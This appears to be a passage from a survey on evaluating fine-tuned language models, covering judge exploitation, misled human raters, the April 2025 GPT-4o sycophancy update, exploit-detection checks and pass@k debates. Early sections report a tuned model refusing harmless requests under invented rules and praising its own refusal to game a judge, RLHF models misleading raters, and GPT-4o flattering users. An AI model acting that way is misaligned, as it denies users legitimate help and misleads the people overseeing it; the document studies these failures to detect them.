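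The judges that had learned the gold judge's reasoning passed the two-judge test, since the two scores rose together. But the gold score had improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggested that the models had found a new strategy. The researchers read over 100 answers from one model, based on Llama 3.1 8B. It refused ordinary, harmless requests, cited an invented rule against them, and added an assessment that praised the refusal. The gold judge gave these answers high scores.

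The researchers had already included a rule against manipulative answers in the gold judge's instructions. They then tried several versions aimed at this pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it. The tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. This was slightly higher than the score of DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. The tuned Llama model scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, and the other two tuned models scored lower on Arena-Hard.

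A likely explanation is that a judge trained on the gold judge's reasoning also learns its weaknesses, so an answer that exploits one will often exploit the other. The researchers measured agreement on ordinary answers, which is weak evidence of how either judge would treat a kind of answer new to both. The evaluation with GPT-4.1 used a different comparison method and different questions, but GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, and the two may share some weaknesses.

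So a second language model is not enough as a gold measure. If the score it gives falls while the training judge's rises, that is good evidence that something is wrong. But if both rise, the answers may be better, or both judges may be making the same mistake. In this case, reading the answers was enough to tell which.

### Misled human raters

People can make the same kind of mistake. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing. They used questions about long texts from the QuALITY benchmark and programming problems from the APPS benchmark. They gave people a limited time, such as 3 to 10 minutes, to decide whether an answer was correct, and compared their decisions with the known solutions.

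After training, the models convinced people more often but did not solve the tasks better. The raters' false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that they accept as correct, rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS, as Wen and colleagues report. Approval depends on this rate as well as on accuracy:

approval = accuracy × share of right answers accepted + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted.

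In an invented example, a model is right half the time, and raters accept 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so approval is 65%. If training makes the wrong answers more persuasive and raters accept 64% of them, approval rises to 77% although accuracy hasn't changed.

The evidence for this effect is now disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. They corrected the bugs in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute the general argument that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

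If the critics are right, the original experiment may still show that people accept many wrong answers from a model that has exploited its judge. But it would not show that ordinary training produces such a model, and evaluators should not use its figures to estimate how often raters of health advice are misled. The design is still useful because it measures approval and accuracy separately. For health advice, an evaluator could ask laypeople which answers they would trust and physicians which answers are correct. The evaluator could then compare the false-positive rate, meaning the share of incorrect answers that laypeople trust, before and after tuning.

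### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A problem of this kind occurred in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o released on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

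The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (OpenAI, quoted in Willison, 2025). Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The company explained that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). In an earlier statement, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

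DeepLearning.AI's article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations before release missed the update's sycophancy. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but they had not been explicitly told to look for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well in A/B tests, in which different groups of users receive different versions.

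Those A/B tests and the new reward both relied on users' immediate reactions, so a model trained to please users would tend to do well on both. Suppose a patient writes that he feels fine and wants to stop taking lithium. An answer that congratulates him on trusting his instincts may earn a thumbs-up, although stopping suddenly could cause a relapse. Similar users would prefer the same answer in an A/B test. OpenAI's account is self-reported and doesn't isolate the effect of each change, so it can't show how much of the problem the thumbs ratings caused. But it does show why the people who supply the ratings shouldn't be the only ones who test the result.

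### Signs of exploitation and how to check them

No single measurement would have caught all of these failures. The table lists warning signs to look for during training, each with an innocent explanation and a check that can help determine whether the model is exploiting the judge.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The judge score rises while the gold score falls | The gold judge dislikes the new style | Physicians compare the peak version with the latest one after rewriting both in the same style |
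| The judge score or gold score suddenly rises faster | The model has learned a useful skill | Experts read answers from before and after the change |
| The same phrases, headings or claims appear in answers to unrelated questions | The format is useful | Remove the repeated passage and score the answers again |
| The rubric score rises, but graders without the rubric prefer the earlier model | They prefer short answers | Physicians count false claims and missing warnings in both models' answers |
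| Approval rises, but accuracy on checked questions doesn't | The answers are clearer | Measure how often raters accept wrong answers |
| More answers are refusals or reach the maximum length | More of the requests call for a refusal or a long answer | Report refusals and unfinished answers separately for the same questions |

Removing a suspicious passage from an answer is an easy way to test whether that passage raised the score. If an answer loses 4 of its 9 points when an editor deletes a paragraph of self-praise, and physicians consider the advice unchanged, the judge was rewarding the self-praise. Repeating this on fifty answers shows whether the effect is general. The test works only for features somebody has already noticed, so someone has to read the answers carefully first.

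Experts should read a random sample of full answers from every version the developer might release, before they see the rubric, the judge's scores or any list of known exploits. Those checking health advice also need enough time and a reference work to check unfamiliar claims, since hurried experts can be misled too.

The sample size depends on how rare a problem the evaluator wants to find. If a fraction p of all answers contains an exploit, the chance that n random answers contain none is (1 − p)^n. A sample of 60 answers therefore has about a 5% chance of missing an exploit that affects 5% of answers. If the exploit affects only 1% of answers, the evaluator needs about 300 answers to keep the chance of missing it at 5%. If dangerous errors are likely to cluster in one area, such as drug interactions, the evaluator should draw a separate sample from that area.

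Experts can also find exploits quickly by reading the answers with the highest judge scores and those whose scores rose most during training, where successful exploits tend to be concentrated. Only the random sample, however, can show how common an exploit is. Once experts have found one, the developer can add examples of it to the judge's audit, correct the judge or the rubric, and resume training from a version saved before the exploit appeared.

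## Testing whether the capability was already in the base model

Suppose physicians still prefer the tuned model's content after an editor has rewritten both models' answers in one style, and a careful reading finds no exploitation of the judge. The evaluator then has to find out whether training brought out an ability the base model already had or added a new one. If the ability was already there, a better prompt or a few expert examples might achieve the same gain with less effort, and further training will eventually have nothing left to bring out. If the ability is new, tests of the base model are a poor guide to what the tuned model can do.

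### Comparing pass@k curves

The usual test is to sample many answers to the same questions from the base model and the tuned model, then compare their pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct, as k grows. If the tuned model leads at k = 1 but the base model catches up at large k, training has mostly made the base model's existing correct answers more likely. If the lead persists at large k, that suggests the tuned model learned something new.

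In an invented example with 100 questions, the base model has a 10% chance of answering each of 80 questions correctly and no chance on the other 20. The tuned model has an 80% chance on each of 60 questions and no chance on the other 40. The tuned model's pass@1 is 48%, compared with 8% for the base model. But the base model has the higher pass@k from k = 14, and at k = 64 it solves 80% of the questions while the tuned model solves 60%.

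In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found curves of this shape in maths, programming and visual reasoning. They compared models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The base models had no worked examples in their prompts, so the comparison may understate what they can do.

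Since a correct final answer can be a lucky guess, the researchers read the reasoning on the hardest problems. In school maths, the base model solved 25 problems in less than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. The figures for the trained model were 25 and 23. The pattern was the same for programming problems, where a guess will hardly ever pass every unit test.

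Yue and colleagues also argue that the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. Their measure is perplexity,

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)),

where T is the number of tokens in the solution. Low perplexity means that the base model finds the tokens predictable on average. On two competition problems, the trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model. But an average can hide a decisive exception. A single token with a probability of 0.1% raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by only 0.7%, although the base model would choose that token just once in a thousand attempts.

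A model may lose the ability to solve some problems during training because it rarely solved them to begin with. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer, so training rarely has a solution to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this as the reason standard training stays within the base model's range. Updates for other problems also change the same parameters, which can make the rare solution even rarer.

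*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses fall mainly on problems the base model rarely solves. Keeping the trained model close to the base model on those problems preserved the rare solutions. But in experiments by Yue's group, a small KL penalty on every problem left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

### Problems the base model never solved

Liu, Diao and colleagues reported a different result in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, also with verifiable rewards. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded on every attempt, although the base model had failed in all its samples. They attribute this to the long training and the unfamiliar kinds of reasoning tasks. If so, studies that use shorter runs on familiar maths problems could easily miss the effect.

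A base model that fails all 256 attempts at a question may still have a small chance of success, with a 95% upper limit of 1.2%. If fine-tuning raises its success rate to 100%, that is new learning for most practical purposes, since few people will pay experts to check hundreds of answers to one question. If the fine-tuned model succeeds only once in 256 attempts, the difference may be due to chance.

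Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a fall in pass@256 doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is almost exactly 1. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256 further, but it can still narrow the range of answers. In their run, pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

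Chen and colleagues tracked individual problems and found that some the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, while a larger number that had been solvable no longer were. Chance explains part of this movement in both directions, because a model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts. Their second experiment is stronger evidence. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

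In the invented example, the tuned model's 60 solvable questions might include 5 of the 20 that the base model could never answer. It would then have gained 5 questions and lost 25, but its overall curve would look the same as if it had gained none and lost 20. An evaluator should therefore compare the two models question by question, not only by their overall curves.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with verifiable rewards and tested it on 120 competition problems. Like the Qwen Pilot Team, they put some of the trained model's tokens into the base model's solutions. They did this wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which was at about 4% of tokens.

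| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Base model with the trained model's choices | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The base model caught up with the trained model only at k = 256, in line with the results of Yue's group. But the combined version solved significantly more problems there than the trained model. The trained model's choices therefore helped on problems that it could not solve itself in 256 attempts, probably because its own answers had become too similar. The combined version's lead over the base model may be due to chance, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that training created solutions the base model could never have found.

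They also tested how much of the gain they could get without the trained model. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the pass@1 gain. That part was clearly latent in the base model, since a single word brought it out. The trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but a rule that inserted "Wait" at certain points lowered the base model's accuracy from 10% to 4.5%.

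Training may add more when a task requires several steps with a tool. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to search a small document collection. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, it solved 81 of 100 within 64 attempts, compared with 77 before training. It solved 5 questions that it had not solved before and failed 1 that it had. Training on expert demonstrations for the same problems lowered the number solved to 73.

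Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning enlarged what the model could do, but the counts are small. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as the observed 5 to 1 would occur 22% of the time. On maths problems, which were outside the training, the model gained 3 and lost 3. The starting model had also already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so it was not a base model. Still, an assistant that must look up a patient's medicines and then check each for interactions faces a similar task, so it should be tested separately.

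The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a middle position as the current consensus. When the base model already succeeds, reinforcement learning mainly selects among its existing solutions, but it may produce new behaviour near the edge of the model's competence. The survey also cites a proof that a family of reinforcement learning algorithms cannot make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. That limit rarely applies in practice, because a base model almost always has some chance of producing one.

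### What carries over to a learned judge

All these studies trained models with verifiable rewards rather than a learned judge of helpfulness, so their figures don't show how much of a gain in health advice comes from capability already in the base model.

The basic mechanism carries over, since training against a judge also reinforces only what the model writes. But a judge usually gives graded scores. A pass-or-fail check would score eight wrong answers about lithium the same, while a judge may give more credit to one that mentions the kidneys. Graded scores can lead the model step by step to a correct explanation it would not otherwise have found, or into the judge's errors.

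Pass@k is also weaker evidence of knowledge in health advice than in maths, because a model can easily guess "safe" or "unsafe". Physicians should therefore count an answer as correct only if it also explains that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels.

The evaluator can also test whether the base model recognises its correct answers by showing it pairs of its own answers, one right and one wrong, and asking which is correct. If it chooses well, it has usable knowledge that its default answers don't reflect, much as Wen and colleagues found when they trained models on labels the models had produced themselves. If it chooses at random, the correct answers may be just guesses, and the judge may have supplied the knowledge of which to prefer.

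A practical test can focus on questions that the tuned model answers correctly and the base model gets wrong by default. For 50 such questions, an evaluator could draw 100 answers each from the base model, using the best prompt, and have physicians check them. If none of the 100 answers to a question is correct, the tuned model may have learned something new, although the base model's success rate on that question could still be as high as 3%. The evaluator should then repeat the test on the tuned model with the same number of attempts. The test should also include some questions that only the base model answered correctly, to find out which abilities were lost in training.

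### Training on random rewards

Fine-tuning can produce a genuine improvement for reasons mostly unrelated to what the reward measured. A developer can check for this by repeating the training with a reward that carries no information about quality.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding wrong answers by about 24, and rewarding answers at random by 21.4. At first sight, the model seems to have needed hardly any information from the reward.

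Part of this gain came from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that several studies of reinforcement learning, including this one, tested the untrained models with unsuitable settings, and that a gain in reasoning should at least exceed what ordinary prompting can achieve. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a commentary on the study, gives the disputed starting score as 49.4% and the corrected one as 64.3%. With the corrected score, the gain from random rewards shrinks to 6.5 points and the gain from correct rewards to 14.2, so random rewards produce 46% as much gain as correct rewards, instead of 74%.

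The test is also in doubt because Qwen2.5-Math-7B appears to have seen many of the MATH-500 problems during pretraining. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that the model could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Random rewards did little or nothing for Llama and OLMo 2 models, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on a competition held in 2025.

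*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains from random rewards to the limit on how far each update can shift a token's probability. A limit of about a fifth of the current probability restrains a token at 10% once it reaches about 12%, but a token at 90% would reach 100% before the limit applied. Random updates can therefore favour what the model already tends to do. For Qwen, this included reasoning in computer code, which often led to correct answers. Other researchers think the limit's effect is too small to explain the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports results on data its authors believe to be uncontaminated, and says the limit works by changing how varied the answers are.

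*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, so contamination can't be the whole explanation. The paper compared two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when it had begun to train on more carefully selected text. Both versions trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later version gained 13.7.

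Mao and colleagues emphasise their best runs, one of which reached 80%. Picking the best of 16 runs exaggerates the effect, but the averages still show that the starting model influences the result. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens, and training could still raise accuracy from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% if the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The instruction contained no answers, so it seems to have helped by bringing out a method the model already had.

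A developer with a learned judge can run this control by shuffling the judge's scores among the answers to each question. The scores keep their spread but lose their connection with quality. If the tuned model gains 8 points on the gold measure with the real scores and 5 with shuffled ones, the judge's preferences explain at most about 3 points. The control needs several repetitions because results with random rewards vary a lot between runs.

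### Sharpening the base model without training

Another control uses no rewards and changes no parameters. If training only makes the base model's likely answers more likely, then a different way of sampling should have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by sampling from a sharpened distribution in which each answer y has a probability proportional to

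p(y | x)^α,

where p is the base model's probability and α was 4. An answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Raising the probability of whole answers to a power differs from sampling at a low temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Low-temperature sampling can favor a first token that leads to many less probable answers over one that leads to a single very probable answer. Sharpening the distribution over whole answers can favor the second token instead.

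Nobody can calculate these probabilities for all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate them. The program writes a block of 192 tokens. It then picks a random earlier position, rewrites the text from there and accepts the new version y′ in place of y with probability

min{1, [p(y′)^α q(y | y′)] / [p(y)^α q(y′ | y)]},

where q is the probability of proposing one version from the other. After ten such attempts it moves on to the next block. In their maths experiment, the method generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

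| Method | MATH500 (maths) | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 (helpfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 1.6% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 2.1% |
| Sharpened sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 2.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on maths problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 2.4% |

In maths, sharpened sampling recovered 87% of the gain from training. But a low temperature alone recovered 67%, and the starting score of 49.6% is almost the same as a starting score that critics of *Spurious Rewards* consider 15 points too low. Sharpened sampling therefore contributes closer to 6 points than to 25 in maths. A language model judged helpfulness, and the trained model was trained on maths, so the helpfulness scores don't compare sharpening with training for helpfulness.

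Zhang and colleagues obtained weaker results when they tested the method against a better baseline. On MATH-500, the method raised Qwen3-4B's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while training raised it to 84.4%. On harder competition problems, the method brought no consistent gain, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. These failures may be partly due to how the method approximates its intended distribution. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the original sampler as needing a lot of compute and being slow to reach that distribution. *Power-SMC* (2026) targets the same distribution, runs 7 to 40 times faster, and did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons. The evidence that training does more than sharpen the base model's distribution is good but will remain incomplete until someone tries such samplers on the harder problems.

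For health advice, sharpening can easily favour the wrong answer. Suppose 90% of the base model's answers about lithium are vague and spread evenly over 1,000 wordings, and 5% give the warning, split evenly between two standard wordings. With α = 4, the warning becomes about 1,200 times as probable as all the vague answers together. But if the other 5% give a false reassurance in one stock sentence, that sentence becomes eight times as probable as the warning. Sharpening favours consistent wording, which is a poor guide to accuracy when a myth is usually repeated in the same words.

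### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The question of what fine-tuning adds predates the pass@k dispute. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model into a capable assistant on 1,000 examples. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model's knowledge and abilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", while later training teaches it which formats to use with users.

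Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) object that performance on many tasks keeps improving long after the first few examples. They reason that if the base model already had the ability, a little fine-tuning should be enough to reach maximum performance. Defenders of the view that the ability was already there can answer that bringing it out fully may take many examples. The dispute is hard to settle while "knowledge" and "superficial" have no agreed measure.

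Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose one. The complexity of a task T at score δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the score:

C(T_δ) = min {length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ}.

If the program can also use a model's parameters θ free of charge, the complexity becomes

C(T_δ | θ) = min {length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ}.

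The difference, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is the information the model contains about the task. A short program for using the model might consist of a prompt, training examples with the code to train on them, or a small set of parameter changes. According to the hypothesis, many useful tasks are complex without a pretrained model but simple with one.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers searched for short ones, which gives an upper bound on its length. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, their base models scored between 3% and 30% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%, and one of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. For translation from English into French, a program of half a kilobyte raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard quality scale.

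Reaching the best score took much longer programs. Olmo 3 7B needed about 625 kilobytes for GSM8K and 3 megabytes for an instruction-following test. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, needed about 6 gigabytes to reach its best maths score of 58.4%. After their developers had fully fine-tuned these models, programs longer than about 1 kilobyte hardly improved scores further, and SmolLM3 reached 82.8%.

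Half a kilobyte is too small to hold a course in school maths, so most of what the program needed must have been in the base model already. This supports the hypothesis, but the critics can also cite these results. The best scores took far more information, and fine-tuning raised SmolLM3's best maths score by 24 points. A program of 6 gigabytes is also long enough to hold a complete replacement for a model with 3 billion parameters, so a result at that length shows little about what the original model contained.

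The evidence is also limited because the developers' fine-tuning data included training examples for GSM8K and the instruction test, which may explain part of the improvement. Shorter programs than those found may also reach the base models' best scores. Program length does not account for computing time either. A few kilobytes of code can contain the rules of Go and a training procedure that learns to play at a superhuman level, given enough computation. A short program is therefore evidence of existing ability only if the task would need a long one without the model, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not measure.

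### How much information the ratings contain

A similar calculation limits what human ratings can add. A label that states which of two answers is better carries at most 1 bit, so 50,000 labels carry at most 50,000 bits, or about 6 kilobytes. Processing cannot increase this amount. If the starting model, the texts, the judge's own starting model and all random choices are fixed, then

information about the labels in the tuned model ≤ information in the labels ≤ 50,000 bits.

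The amount of useful information is usually smaller. If raters pick the better answer 70% of the time and their errors are independent, each label carries only about 0.12 bits about which answer is better, so all 50,000 labels carry about 740 bytes.

As the half-kilobyte programs show, 740 bytes can be enough to bring out an existing skill, though it is far too little to hold a medical textbook. The bound doesn't rule out learning some new facts. Identifying one pair among 2,000 medicines takes about 21 bits, so 50,000 bits could in principle identify thousands of interactions, provided the raters knew them and the compared answers mentioned them. The bound limits the total amount a model can learn from the labels, so it makes large-scale new learning from lay ratings implausible, but it doesn't establish whether the model learned about lithium that way.

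### When the judge knows more than the base model

The bound covers only the labels, which may not be the only source of information. Developers often build the judge on a different or stronger model, which may contain medical knowledge that the starting model lacks. A judge with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes, over two million times as much as the labels. Answers by other models in the rating data, or a pharmacist's rubric, can also add outside knowledge.

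This knowledge can reach the tuned model through the scores. Suppose the starting model warns about lithium and ibuprofen once in a thousand answers and has no internal sign that this answer is right. A stronger judge can recognize the interaction and scores the warning highly whenever it appears. After enough rounds, the tuned model gives the warning by default. The starting model could already produce the warning, but the information that it was correct came from the judge. A pass@1,000 test would classify this as extraction, although nobody could have used the starting model alone to tell which of its thousand answers to trust.

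The judge's scores carry little information. If a run marks 500,000 answers as pass or fail, the scores carry at most 500,000 bits, or about 62 kilobytes. A finer scale can carry more.

The closest evidence comes from distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's answers. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had trained on solutions by its much larger model R1. The distilled version stayed clearly ahead of the base model as the number of attempts per problem, k, grew, unlike the versions trained with verifiable rewards. This shows that a stronger model can extend a weaker one's range, but it applies to training against a judge only by analogy, because the distilled model learned from complete solutions instead of scores.

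A direct test would use the same ratings to train two judges, one built on the base model and one on a stronger model, and then tune the base model against each. The test questions would be ones that the base model gets wrong even when sampled many times, and whose right answers it cannot recognise. If only the stronger judge leads to correct answers on these questions, it probably supplied the knowledge. If both judges lead to the same gain, the gain more likely came from the base model or the ratings. The difference affects what a clinic needs to check, because a model that has learned medicine from a judge may also have learned the judge's medical errors.

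### Changes inside the network

Researchers have also tested this by examining models' parameters and internal activity. Jain and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small models on artificial tasks whose solutions they understood in detail. Fine-tuning usually added a thin "wrapper" that changed when the model used an existing ability, and rarely removed or rebuilt the ability itself. A little further training could restore the original behaviour.

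Later work on large models is consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which reinforcement learning changed only a small part of the network, and others in which base models already had behaviors such as checking their work, so training mainly taught them when to use these behaviors. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that adapters can adjust a model to a new task by adding a small set of parameters, less than 1% of the number in the model itself. Some of the short programs in their experiments used adapters.

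A small change in the parameters can greatly affect what a model can do. Linking two existing skills might require changing very few parameters and still let the model solve problems it had never solved before. A large change, however, may only alter the tone of every answer. Even the number of changed parameters is uncertain, because a computer stores each parameter with limited precision and rounding can erase a very small change.

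The result can also depend on which parameters are trained. One group of researchers trained only a model's final layer, found that this did not produce good results in maths, and concluded that fine-tuning for reasoning is more than superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that other short programs did much better, and that there is no reason to count only knowledge the final layer can use directly.

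Studies of internal activity often use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact from the numbers inside a model. If a probe can predict from the base model's activity which pairs of medicines are dangerous, that suggests the base model already contains the information. But the probe may have learned the interactions from its own training labels, a concern that Mao and colleagues discuss. Testing the probe on pairs absent from those labels reduces this risk.

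An intervention gives stronger evidence than a probe, because even a successful probe would not show that the base model can use the information when it writes. If shifting the base model's activations along a direction found without any data on lithium makes it warn about ibuprofen and explain why, the knowledge was there before tuning. If the intervention fails, the base model may still have the knowledge in a form that nobody has found a way to use.
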